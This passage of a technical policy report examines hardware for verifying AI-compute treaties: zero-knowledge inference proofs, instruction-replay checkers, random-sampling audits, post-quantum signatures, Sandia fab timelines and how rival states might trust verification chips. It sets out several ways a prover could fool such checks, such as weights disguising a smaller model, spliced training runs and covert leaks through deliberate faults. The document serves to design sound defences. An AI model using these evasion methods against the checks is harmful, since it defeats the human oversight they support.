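An AI service runs many identical copies of the same model at once, which suits these systems, but neural networks fit them badly in other ways. The largest image-matching job that Giraffe could handle had about 100 million gates. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 10 trillion multiply-and-add steps to read 2,048 tokens, or 100,000 times as many, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Neural networks also use floating-point numbers and comparisons, which take many gates in a circuit that can only add and multiply whole numbers. The checking chip also has to read every input, including the model's weights. At the pin speed of Sandia's Eiger chip, reading a trillion one-byte weights would take more than eight minutes.

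Newer proof systems avoid some of these problems. The prover commits to the weights once, with a short fingerprint, so that the verifier never has to read them. For awkward functions, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers of such systems report:

| System | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
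| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on one A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | Whole answers from models with 124 and 270 million parameters | 174 and 86 tokens a minute at best, on server processors |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100, about 1,000 times the plain step |
| Attestable | Answers from a 31-billion-parameter model | 53 tokens a second on one H100 GPU |

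The systems differ in hardware and security settings, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Still, Attestable's figure suggests that overhead is falling quickly. Attestable achieves this figure partly by working directly with 8-bit integers, which GPUs multiply very fast.

Xia and colleagues also ran several provers themselves. For one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as the plain computation. VeriLoRA's fine-tuning step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long. Memory was often the first limit. One fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model, which is much smaller than a frontier model, needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, though it ran on an 80-gigabyte one.

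A valid proof may also establish less than a treaty needs. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a model's size but chooses weights that make it equivalent to a much smaller model, and the proof still passes. A prover could use this attack to claim that a large model had kept its GPUs busy when some of their capacity had gone to undeclared work.

### Repeating every instruction

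*Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, a simpler design that needs no mathematical proof. TrustGuard puts a small trusted chip, the Sentry, between an untrusted computer and all its outside connections. The Sentry reruns the instructions that led to each output before releasing it. It also blocks the output of any program that a trusted authority hasn't signed.

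The Sentry can keep up with a faster processor because the processor sends it the claimed result of every instruction. If a program adds 3 to 5 and then doubles the sum, the processor has to find the 8 before it can compute 16. The Sentry receives both results, so it can check 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16 at the same time. It doesn't need to trust the computer's memory either. It stores the top of a tree of cryptographic codes covering the whole memory, and altered data would not match the tree.

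The Sentry's design takes less than half as many lines of code as a simple processor's. In simulations with a 2 GHz ARM processor, the Sentry slowed programs by less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues also simulated attacks, including a multiplier that gives wrong answers and a processor that changes stored values. Repeating the instructions exposes both.

A Sentry made at MESA could not check a processor that fast. The simulated link between the two chips carries 16 gigabytes a second, at least eight times what Eiger's general-purpose pins can handle. The processor can also finish up to 16 billion instructions a second, so a Sentry running at 100 MHz would have to check 160 in each clock cycle at peak. The Sentry could not check a GPU either, because it would have to repeat all the GPU's calculations.

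TrustGuard might suit a slower computer in the audit room, such as one that reassembles packets and reads the prover's manifest. *SENTRY V3* (Kong, 2024) extends the Sentry to handle context switches, in which a processor moves from one program to another. This would make the Sentry more practical for such a computer. The verifier would still need a specially designed processor, since ordinary ones do not output the result of every instruction.

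### An executor that doesn't know the answer

Zebra and TrustGuard check every result before anyone uses it. An AI agreement can work with less checking, because the verifier only has to find out afterwards whether the prover cheated. Wahby and colleagues mention auditing an untrusted chip's results as an alternative to proofs but leave it to future work, and Cankaya bases his audit room on this idea.

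He calls the room's comparison processor the "instructor" and the AI hardware that reruns the model the "executor". The instructor does not give the executor the prover's claimed result, which might be the text of an answer or an activation tensor (a block of numbers from inside the model). A rigged executor therefore has nothing to copy and can reliably produce a match only by doing the computation.

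But the prover also supplies the inputs, and could try to hide the false result in them for a rigged executor to find. The verifier could make this harder by buying its executors from a source the prover can't influence. The prover would also have to get the false result past the third party's cluster, since the clusters must agree before any verdict leaves the room.

The comparison is simplest if the replay is exact, but AI chips add up long lists of rounded numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya warns that without exact replay, a prover could blame a mismatch on random noise. He points to Verde, a system that got identical results from several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of operations. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) aims for exact replay without slowing the model down.

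### How many answers to check

If a fraction *p* of the prover's records are false, each random pick is true with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent picks are all true with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula given earlier.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of missing every false record is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so *P* is about 95%. If all 300 checks come back clean, the verifier can rule out a violation rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* clean checks, the verifier can therefore rule out rates above about 3/*n* with the same confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% or more takes about 30,000 clean checks.

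At a site that produces a million answers a day, even a 1% violation rate means 10,000 violations. If only one answer in a million breaks the rules, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling works against activities that need many records, such as serving a forbidden model to thousands of users, but offers little protection against a single dangerous answer.

How small a rate the verifier must rule out depends on what the prover stands to gain. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography, under which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

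The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it detects one with probability *q*, then *P* = 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. If replays are not exact, the verifier has to accept small differences. For a prover that keeps its cheating within the accepted range, *q* is zero, and more checks don't help. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) states this problem in its title. A stricter threshold causes false alarms instead. If one honest replay in a thousand fails, a month with 3,200 challenges will produce about three false alarms.

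Randomly checking single steps is not enough to verify a training run. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could join segments of different runs and present them as one. Every segment might then pass a replay even though the declared run never happened. One of their extra tests checks whether the model's performance improved during the run as known scaling laws predict.

Training also produces far more data to store. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to its intermediate results as it goes and later replays random blocks in trusted hardware. It slows training by 11 to 36%, and for a model with 14 billion parameters it stores 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training samples.

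### What remains for the trusted chip

In Cankaya's scheme, most of the trusted chip's work is hashing the records that the prover delivers. One SHA-256 core made in CMOS7 would hash a 1,000-token answer in 5 milliseconds, so an audit of 300 answers would take 1.5 seconds and an audit of 30,000 would take two and a half minutes. For the smaller audit, the executor also has to regenerate 300,000 tokens, which would take one GPU about three minutes at the average rate in Cankaya's 256-GPU pod.

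Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. At zkLLM's reported speed, one A100 could produce 300 proofs in under three days. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback in case they mature. The verifier could take a proof home and check it on its own computers. It would then no longer need comparison processors, but it would still need the taps.

Until proofs can handle frontier models, replay suits a laboratory fab better, since the trusted chip can be very slow. But the chip must be correct, because a flaw in its comparison circuit could let false records through in every audit, and nobody can correct an ASIC once it is made.

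## Taking a design through the fab

Nobody can patch a chip with fixed logic, so most of the work on a verification chip has to happen before the fab starts its first wafer. A custom chip would probably take MESA one to two years from specification to delivery, and the wafers would be in the fab for only about four to seven months of that.

### Fixing the specification

The specification for a pod's tap must give the link speed, the header bytes to skip, the number of packets per hash, how often the tap signs its output, and how it handles damaged packets. Engineers would like to settle these details early, but customers usually delay. According to Teifel and colleagues, Sandia found in an internal study that its customers were putting off their ASICs until very late in a project. The customers cited high costs, long lead times and changing requirements, and they had commercial FPGAs to use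 in the meantime.

A verification programme would be under the same pressure, since engineers may want to begin while negotiators are still arguing about the number of packets per hash. The disputed numbers could be settings that the chip accepts once, at installation, and then locks. In 2010, Sandia National Laboratories listed antifuses, which are tiny links that a voltage pulse closes permanently, among the options for CMOS7. If Sandia still offers them, they could hold these settings and also give each chip its own key without a battery.

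### Choosing the cryptography

A tap with a broken hash circuit is useless until someone builds and installs a new one, because the circuit can't be replaced with a software update the way a browser's algorithm can.

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in two cryptographic schemes, according to CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*. One was a simplified version of AES. The other was HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards institute, NIST, was considering adding to its post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack on a weakened version of HAWK takes a few hours, and anyone can check it by running the code, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. HAWK's designers then withdrew it, according to Wetmore's *Claude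 Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

HAWK was only a candidate, but on 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They did not name the algorithms, though they said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. An engineer who ordered masks in November for a chip with an older signature circuit would not know now whether the chip is secure. The safest choice for a new chip is to use only algorithms from the post-quantum standards.

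Those standards offer two kinds of signature. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on a hash function. Its basic step works like this:

1. The signer picks a secret random number, hashes it 15 times in a row, and publishes the result.
2. To sign the digit 6, the signer reveals the number reached after six hashes.
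3. The verifier hashes that number nine more times and checks that the result matches the published one.

A forger can easily turn the 6 into a 7 by hashing once more, but can't turn it into a 5 without running the hash backwards. The signer therefore also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises. Each set of secrets is safe for only one message, so the signer prepares many sets and joins their published numbers in a tree of hashes. The top of the tree is the public key. (SLH-DSA adds a second kind of tree for the message itself, also built from hashes.)

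A tap already has a SHA-3 core, which SLH-DSA can use for nearly all its work. The designers would mainly have to add a controller that feeds the core. ML-DSA also needs a hash core, but it has to multiply polynomials too. It discards unsuitable signatures and tries again, taking about four or five attempts on average. It therefore needs more circuitry and memory, which creates more places for a design error.

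SLH-DSA signatures are large and slow to make. At the lowest security level, the fast version's signatures are 17,088 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. Each takes roughly 100,000 hash steps, or about 25 milliseconds on a SHA-3 core at 100 MHz. If each hash covers 100 packets, a pod's tap produces about 3,850 hashes a second, too many to sign one by one. But it can join a second's worth of hashes in a tree and sign only the top hash. Signing then takes about 2.5% of the core's time and adds 14% to the data the tap sends out.

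SLH-DSA also makes the tap depend on fewer assumptions. If someone broke SHA-3, the tap's fingerprints would be worthless whatever signature it used, so a signature built from SHA-3 adds no new way to fail. ML-DSA adds the assumption that a lattice problem is hard to solve. HAWK also relied on a lattice problem, but a different one, so its failure is little direct evidence about ML-DSA.

The joint statement is also mildly reassuring about SHA-3. The post-quantum standards use SHA-3 or its close relatives throughout, so a serious weakness in SHA-3 would probably have affected them. The evidence for SHA-256 is weaker, because SLH-DSA offers it only as an alternative. A cautious designer could include both functions and send out both fingerprints, so that a forger would have to break both. One SHA-3 core and two SHA-256 cores would use about 31% of the gates on Sandia's Eiger chip.

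### Prototyping and checking the logic

Engineers next load the circuit into a commercial FPGA, where each correction takes an afternoon, and run it on real network traffic. Ma and colleagues warn that converting an FPGA design to an ASIC can cause problems. A modern FPGA is much faster than Sandia's CMOS7 chips and has memory blocks that they lack, so a prototype can easily come to depend on speed or memory that the final chip won't have. The engineers should run the prototype at the final chip's speed and give it no more memory than that chip will have.

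The team then moves the design to the fab's design kit, a set of files that describes the fab's transistors, standard cells and layout rules. Software uses the kit to turn the hardware description into CMOS7 gates and predict how fast they will run. The team can take its design to almost any fab before this step, but switching fabs afterwards means redoing the layout and the timing checks.

The hashing core is easy to verify because NIST publishes test inputs with the correct outputs, and the circuit is small enough to prove mathematically that it matches the standard for every input. The packet logic is riskier because a tap might hash a million ordinary packets correctly and then lose one when two very short packets arrive back to back, which would cause an honest prover to fail an audit.

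Teifel and colleagues' flow chart for a Sandia chip includes two formal reviews, one when the designers hand over the finished logic and one just before tape-out, the release of the final layout for mask making. Between the reviews, software places and connects the gates, checks that every signal arrives on time, simulates the result, and generates the patterns that testers later use to find manufacturing faults.

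### Sharing a wafer

A custom CMOS7 chip needs patterns for all 24 mask levels. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multi-Project Wafer Program* (2019) describes a cheaper option, where Sandia puts several customers' designs side by side on one set of masks. The customers split the cost of the masks and wafers, and Sandia's engineers help with design, testing and packaging. Sandia has offered these shared runs to outside customers since 2010. It recommends them for small quantities as well as prototypes, so a programme that needs few chips may never need to buy its own production masks.

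The drawback of shared runs is the wait for the next one. Sandia's public material gives no schedule for CMOS7, but in 2017 the lab generally offered two or three shared runs a year for silicon photonics. At that rate, a team that just missed a run would wait four to six months. Customers on shared runs may also have to wait behind others, since a Sandia presentation describes this route as the cheapest but with "decreased priority".

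### ViArray: chips that are already half made

The ViArray avoids most of this delay. Sandia makes and stores ViArray wafers in advance, with all the transistors and the lower metal wiring in place. The one custom mask sets the positions of the vias, the vertical connections between two of the metal layers. Sandia then completes the remaining layers.

Reported times from tape-out to finished wafers range from two to four weeks. ViASIC (2008), the company that licensed the underlying technology to Sandia, announced a turnaround of two weeks, compared with the usual 8 to 12. In 2011, Ma and colleagues gave three weeks and called this four to five times as fast as a custom ASIC, which implies 12 to 15 weeks for the custom chip. Teifel and colleagues later gave two to four weeks. MESA may be faster now, because Sandia News reports that by January 2025 the silicon team had halved its production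 cycles for CMOS7 and CMOS8, though it doesn't give the times in weeks.

Quick turnaround also lets some ViArray users skip the FPGA and test successive versions of the real chip in their system. The drawback is that a ViArray has only about a third as many gates per square millimetre as custom logic, plus some memory. The lower density isn't a problem for a pod's tap, because its hashing core fits easily on an Eiger chip.

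The tap's gigabit receiver is a bigger problem because it is a new analogue circuit, which engineers can't build from a ViArray's ready-made parts or test properly on an FPGA. They could put it on a small custom chip, test it on a shared wafer, and connect it to an Eiger chip that does the hashing. The comparison processor could use Eiger alone, and the tamper sensor could use Whistler. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) still listed both platforms.

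The half-made wafers also make sabotage harder, because someone who tampers with them can't know which gates will end up in the hashing circuit. Ma and colleagues suggest that a ViArray could remain somewhat trustworthy even if an uncontrolled fab made the base wafers, as long as a trusted fab finished them.

### Packaging, testing and acceptance

Testers touch each die on the finished wafer with fine needles and run the test patterns. After packaging, the chips go through more tests and burn-in, a powered run that identifies weak chips so they can be removed. A new custom chip normally needs its own needle card and test boards, which take time to make, but all designs on the same ViArray platform use the same card and boards.

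Qualifying a chip for a nuclear weapon takes far more work. *MESA complex starts largest production series in its history* (Holmes, 2015) describes how Sandia began preparing in July 2011 to make ten chip products for three weapons, and started production in October 2014. More than 100 people took part, and they had to check off 1,000 items before the first production wafer.

A chip for a data centre could skip the tests for extreme radiation and decades of storage, along with formal acceptance by NNSA. It should keep burn-in, temperature cycling, and tests for static electricity and long-term wear, since it still has to be reliable. A ViArray chip would start with some of this testing already done, because Sandia runs the radiation, life, static and packaging tests once for each platform and reuses the results for later designs.

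The final check before acceptance should be that the chip works at full speed. To test the controller of the W80-4 warhead, Sandia built a platform that runs the actual chips and software at full operating speed. A verification programme could play the same recorded traffic to the finished tap, the FPGA prototype and a software model, and reject any chip whose hashes differ. Sandia also puts a barcode-like mark on individual devices. The programme could do the same to match each chip it ships to its test results.

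### A timetable

The table gives durations in weeks for a chip that works the first time. Only the fab times are based on published sources. The rest are rough estimates for a small digital chip and an experienced team, and they exclude any wait for a shared wafer.

| Step | Custom CMOS7 chip | ViArray chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, including cryptography | 8–16 | 8–16 | Estimate |
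| Logic design, FPGA prototype and verification | 16–32 | 16–32 | Estimate |
| Layout and final review | 6–10 | 3–6 | Estimate |
| Masks and prototype wafers | 8–15 | 2–4 | ViASIC; Ma and colleagues; Teifel and colleagues |
| Packaging and testing of prototypes | 4–8 | 4–8 | Estimate |
| Production wafers | 8–15 | 2–4 | As for prototype wafers |
| Packaging, burn-in, acceptance and shipping | 8–12 | 8–12 | Estimate |
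| Total | 58–108 | 43–82 | |

The ViArray saves only a quarter of the total time because design and verification take so long on either route. It helps much more if a government does the design work before a treaty is agreed. With a proven design and stored base wafers, the last two steps would take 10 to 16 weeks, which meets Cankaya's target of deployment within months. The programme could change the circuit after the negotiators settle the details, though it would then have to repeat some of the verification.

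### How a run goes wrong

If a logic error gets past the reviews, it will probably show up when engineers compare the first chips with the FPGA prototype. On a custom chip, the correction may need many new masks and another 8 to 15 weeks in the fab. On a ViArray, it needs one new mask and two to four weeks, unless the error is in the base wafer. Sandia's first ViArray had a base wafer problem. Two customer designs worked at the first attempt, but engineers found that they couldn't disconnect unused transistors from the power supply, which threatened yield and reliability. They had to redesign the underlying fabric, and the result was Eiger. If an error is found only after installation, the verifier has to replace every chip made from the same mask, because they all have the error.

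Engineers discover low yield at the needle test, when too many dies on a wafer fail. They then have to work out whether they were unlucky or the process has drifted. This is difficult in a low-volume fab, where a custom design may run on only a few wafers. Sandia's engineers have more data for comparison because ViArray designs share the same base wafers and the lab regularly runs a standard test design through the line.

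A queue in packaging delays the chips but is easy to miss at first, because the wafers still come out on time and pass their tests. There is no public evidence of such a queue at Sandia, but Holmes quotes a fab manager who says that MESA builds wafers early to leave time for dicing, packaging and delivery. A verification programme should also allow for this time, or arrange an outside packaging supplier in advance and accept a gap in custody.

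### Competition with weapons work

A weapons programme that needs the production line could delay even a flawless chip design, because weapons programmes have no other supplier. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests money for seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. The first W80-4 is due in the 2027 fiscal year, when full development of the W93 also begins. Sandia's engineers are already designing non-nuclear parts for the W93, the first new US nuclear weapon under development in nearly 30 years, according to *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* (Vigil, 2026). Sandia has also said that its chip deliveries to weapons customers are scheduled ten years ahead.

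None of this shows how full the line is. Two of the three weapons in the 2014 production series, the B61-12 and the W88 Alteration 370, have since completed their modernisation programmes, which should have freed some capacity. In 2015 the fab ran 24 hours a day, five days a week, so weekend work could in principle have added 40% to its hours. By January 2025, the silicon team had delivered 186 consecutive lots on or ahead of schedule. MESA started about 1,000 wafers a year around 2016, so a typical lot of 25 would be only 2.5% of a year's starts, and one small order for verification chips would displace little weapons work. The greater risk is that the order would have to wait when machines or engineers were scarce.

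Machines will sometimes be scarce because Sandia is replacing old ones. The budget document lists four replacements at $10 million each. A track, which coats wafers with light-sensitive material and develops the pattern, is funded in fiscal year 2026. A stepper, which projects the mask pattern onto the wafer, follows in 2028, and another of each in 2029. Every lot passes through both types of machine many times, and engineers will have to requalify the process on each new machine. Sandia also plans to modernise the ageing silicon fab and build new cleanroom space for lithography, and construction could disrupt production further.

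A major upgrade can last much longer. Sandia National Laboratories expected the change to 8-inch wafers to take three years, although prototyping resumed after just over a year. The weapons programmes had their stored wafers, but a new customer with none would have had to wait or go elsewhere. Information about unplanned breakdowns is harder to find because Sandia's publications mostly report successes.

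Like the weapons programmes, a verification programme could protect itself by having Sandia make and store ViArray base wafers before the stepper replacement in 2028. Finishing them would still take time on the line, but far less than a full run. SkyWater, which accepts designs for shared runs at 90 nm, could serve as a fallback. To use it, a team would have to prepare a second layout in advance, because starting one after MESA's line became unavailable would add months.

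## Whether the other side could accept the chips

If MESA delivered a batch of taps and the United States asked to install them in Chinese data centres, American officials would have good reasons to trust the chips, including Sandia National Laboratories' experience making security hardware. Sandia says it designed and made a secure processor, the Common Authentication Module, in its own trusted flow to meet strict requirements from the National Security Agency (NSA). But the NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so a Chinese official would see its approval as a reason for distrust. The chips a government trusts most may therefore be those from its own weapons laboratory, which a rival would be least likely to trust.

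### Who actually has to trust the chip

The American half of this argument is strong, but a Chinese intelligence service would know which fab to infiltrate. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) calls the chips in Air Force weapons "an obvious target for malicious acts", especially when planning documents identify them as critical. Treaty chips would be just as easy to identify.

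Many more people handle a commercial FPGA, but a saboteur can't easily tell which of a million identical parts will end up in a tap. Sandia's control over production probably matters more than this anonymity. Sandia's half-made ViArray wafers offer some control and some anonymity.

Whether China could accept the chips depends on the device. In Cankaya's system, China can recompute everything that an American tap sends out, so it doesn't need to know what is inside the chip. It could also shield the tap's case to block a hidden radio. Only America therefore needs to trust the tap, and only the owner of a comparison processor needs to trust that processor.

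Watching the outputs of a guarantee processor, or of a tamper sensor that can disable AI chips, would prove little even after years, because a hidden shutdown command might do nothing until a crisis. Both states would need to trust the chip before they installed it.

Baker and colleagues point out that on-chip verification uses the same chip to run AI and to check it. To improve the checking, a government might have to change the supply chain of the whole AI chip. Separate verification devices avoid this and let each government choose its own supplier.

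States already prefer their own equipment in arms control. According to *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, they have collected their own data whenever possible, for example with satellites and ground stations. This works less well for warheads inside sensitive facilities, and for AI data centres, because the inspector's instrument has to be placed near the host's secrets.

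### What nuclear inspectors learned about electronics

Nuclear verification researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Gamma rays from the container would help show this, but would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Researchers therefore built information barriers, instruments that measure the radiation, analyse it internally and display only "pass" or "fail".

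The host has to establish that the instrument can't leak the measurement (certification). The inspector has to establish that the result is genuine and that the host hasn't added a hidden switch that produces a false "pass" (authentication). Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that no instrument had satisfied both sides after thirty years of research. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Most projects aimed for simplicity, but their hardware or software still became fairly complex:

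| Instrument | Processor | Software |
|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186 and an FPGA, 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| AMS/IB | Intel 386 and 486, 25–66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
| TRIS | 586-class | DOS and custom programs |
| UK–Norway Initiative | 8-bit microcontroller, 16 MHz | Custom, open source |
| IBX (Princeton, 2015) | Modern 32-bit processor with an FPGA, 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II (Princeton, 2019) | MOS 6502, 1 MHz | Custom, on an Apple IIe |

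Brookhaven National Laboratory developed CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), one of the earliest of these instruments. It checked an object for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Its software ran without a general-purpose operating system, so inspectors had much less code to examine. The later AMS/IB needed five computers to measure six properties.

TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) came from Sandia, so it is the closest precedent for a Sandia verification chip. It compares an object with a template, a stored measurement of a genuine warhead or component. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) notes that the comparison uses only 16 numbers. The Pantex weapons plant has used an earlier version of the system since 1994 to confirm the identity of stored plutonium cores.

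Despite this record at home, Glaser and colleagues report that nobody had yet authenticated any information barrier. In one case they mention, the United States certified an instrument for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors. The visitors had no way to authenticate the instrument, so they couldn't tell whether the result they saw was genuine. Chinese inspectors would be in the same position if the United States simply handed them a finished guarantee processor.

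Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". He says attempts to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear verification failed for anything more complex than an extremely minimal ASIC. He doesn't give a size limit, so it is unclear whether a hashing core would count as minimal.

Some researchers responded by relying less on electronics. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues propose a warhead check that protects the secret data with a hash that needs no electronics or software. Glaser and colleagues store the template on a 512-bit punched card. The instrument reads the card and displays its SHA-3 hash, so the host can't substitute another card later. The reader can be a simple electromechanical device, but the two sides still have to trust the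 computer that calculates the hash.

AI verification can use little of this because it handles far more data. At 64 bytes per card, the outgoing traffic of one 256-GPU pod would fill 1.5 million punched cards a second. Cankaya's system applies the same idea where it can, by using passive glass splitters that both sides can inspect.

### Old designs and old factories

Kütt and Glaser kept the electronics but chose very old ones. Their IBX II uses an Apple IIe computer with a MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors and was made in an 8-micron (8,000 nm) process, which is more than twenty times as coarse as Sandia's 350 nm. The whole program takes about 4,000 bytes.

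They tested the instrument with a weak cobalt-60 source as the "genuine" object and the same source plus a little caesium-137 as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. A typical inspection would take two to three minutes. Glaser and colleagues later measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, and it passed every time. The old processor was therefore good enough for the task, though neither test used a real warhead.

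Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a decades-old chip like the 6502. It has so little processing power that hiding a useful backdoor in it would be extremely hard, and its makers could hardly have planned to sabotage an instrument that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have also mapped the 6502 from photographs and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so any government can find out how an original should look.

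The second reason doesn't apply to MESA. A new tap would come from an old process, but its designers would know what it was for and which country would rely on it. The same is true of new 6502s, which manufacturers still produce, so Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the age or origin of the parts, or using X-ray microscopy to compare them with the known circuit.

A vintage processor could not replace the tap either. A 6502 running at 1 MHz executes at most 500,000 instructions a second, because each instruction takes at least two clock cycles. A pod sends out 96 million bytes a second, so the processor could not even read the data fast enough, let alone hash them.

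The advantage of a small circuit still applies. A SHA-3 core of 42,490 gates has about 170,000 transistors, forty times as many as the 6502 but less than a millionth of the number in a recent AI chip. It would be hard to trace by hand, but software can compare a circuit of this size with its layout.

### Whether older chips are easier to inspect

To make such a comparison, technicians usually grind and etch a chip until its lowest layers are visible, then photograph them with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that methods which leave the chip intact either need X-rays from a particle accelerator or show too little detail.

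The best public test of the destructive method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). It used several chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research, made at 28, 40, 65 and 90 nm. The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so a red team made small changes to the layout files. A blue team then had to find every place where the chip and layout differed, without knowing what to look for or where.

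The blue team took several thousand images. Its software compared more than 1.5 million standard cells, the ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports these results:

- The team found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5%.
- It found every change at 40, 65 and 90 nm. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a single hair or speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells.
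- It raised about 500 false alarms, or roughly one for every 3,000 cells.

A SHA-3 core has fewer than 42,490 cells, since one cell often contains several gates. The same rate would therefore produce at most about 14 false alarms per core, few enough for people to check by hand.

Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find out why the smallest chip was harder. Their improved software found all the original changes at all four nodes, so better image processing would have prevented the three misses. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same in the images and perform different functions. The 28 nm library had five such pairs, the 40 and 90 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none, so using an older node doesn't guarantee that there are no look-alikes. Designers can avoid this problem by identifying these cells in advance and leaving them out, which Dorschel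 and colleagues expect to make chips only slightly larger or slower.

Even a perfect match doesn't prove that a chip is clean, because researchers have demonstrated Trojans that leave the layout unchanged.

The oldest process in the study was 90 nm. A 350 nm chip should be easier to photograph, because its features are nearly four times as wide and a speck of dust hides fewer of them. But the blue team found every change at 90 nm, so an older process might mainly save time. Someone would also have to check the cells in CMOS7 for look-alikes.

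The inspector also needs a layout they can trust. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is trustworthy and that any sabotage comes later, but a Chinese inspector could not assume this about an American design. China would need the complete layout and enough time to work out what each part does, and the United States might refuse to hand over the layout of its hardened cells. This is a disadvantage of using a weapons fab, separate from the age of its process. SkyWater's 130 nm process has a public design kit, so a chip made with it could be open to both sides from the start.

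*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), surveys the available checks, from design through manufacturing, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also propose neutral verification authorities and ways for chipmakers to share evidence without exposing trade secrets. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey as a reason to avoid jointly trusted processors altogether.

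These conclusions are compatible because a state can use its own chip wherever possible and keep the expensive inspections for the few devices that both sides must trust. For those devices, Ansari argues for a realistic standard, comparable to that of International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, under which tampering should leave evidence but need not be impossible.

### Each side makes its own, and they compare

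The least demanding arrangement for the other side is for each party to build its own device and compare the outputs. Neither government has to open its fab or disclose its chip's layout. If an American processor and a Chinese processor receive the same records and both report a match, the result is false only if both are wrong in the same way.

Cankaya would also like a tap to consist of several simple devices from different supply chains. He cites earlier research, SAFER PATH, which proposed spreading a computation across varied processors in case some contain Trojans. Its prototype tested comparing outputs to some extent, but it used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it provides little evidence of how well physically different chips would work together.

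The main drawback is that a disagreement doesn't show who is at fault, so a government that wants to delay an audit can make its own device fail. Testing before deployment would show how often accidental faults occur, and a third country's processor could help the parties decide which result is wrong.

A rigged American processor could leak information through deliberate faults, but only slowly. If it could fail one of 3,200 challenges a month without arousing suspicion, its choice of which one to fail would convey almost 12 bits. At that rate it could leak a 256-bit key in 22 months, so no long-lived keys should enter the audit room. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take tens of billions of years.

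Comparison works for hashes and verdicts because both sides can calculate the right answer. It works less well for a device that takes physical action. If an American and a Chinese sensor must both detect an intrusion before an AI chip is disabled, either side can block the response, but if one sensor is enough, either side can disable the chip.

### Both sides watch one production run

Alternatively, one fab could make a single batch while observers from both states follow it from mask to finished package. In principle, this could produce a chip that both states trust. The observers would need to check that the masks match the agreed layout, keep the wafers in sight or under seal, and prevent anyone from swapping dies during packaging.

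Keeping one observer on duty throughout a 12-week custom CMOS7 run would take 1,440 hours of work, since the line operates 24 hours a day, five days a week. That is affordable, but most of the important steps happen inside closed machines. An observer can see a wafer enter an ion implanter and come out again without knowing what the machine did to it. To interpret the machine's settings, the observer would need detailed knowledge of the process, which the fab's owner may want to keep secret.

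The nearest precedent is the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007. It was the first project in which a nuclear weapon state and a state without nuclear weapons developed an information barrier together. They published the circuit diagrams and the software. The project showed that two allied countries can design an instrument together, but it didn't show that they can supervise chip production, because their modules used commercially available chips.

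### Drawing chips at random

Inspecting the finished chips is easier. One party makes more than it needs, the other chooses some at random and takes them to its own laboratory, and both use the rest. The choice has to come after production so that the maker can't prepare clean samples. To make the choice fair, each side can commit to a random number before seeing the other's, as in the gateway.

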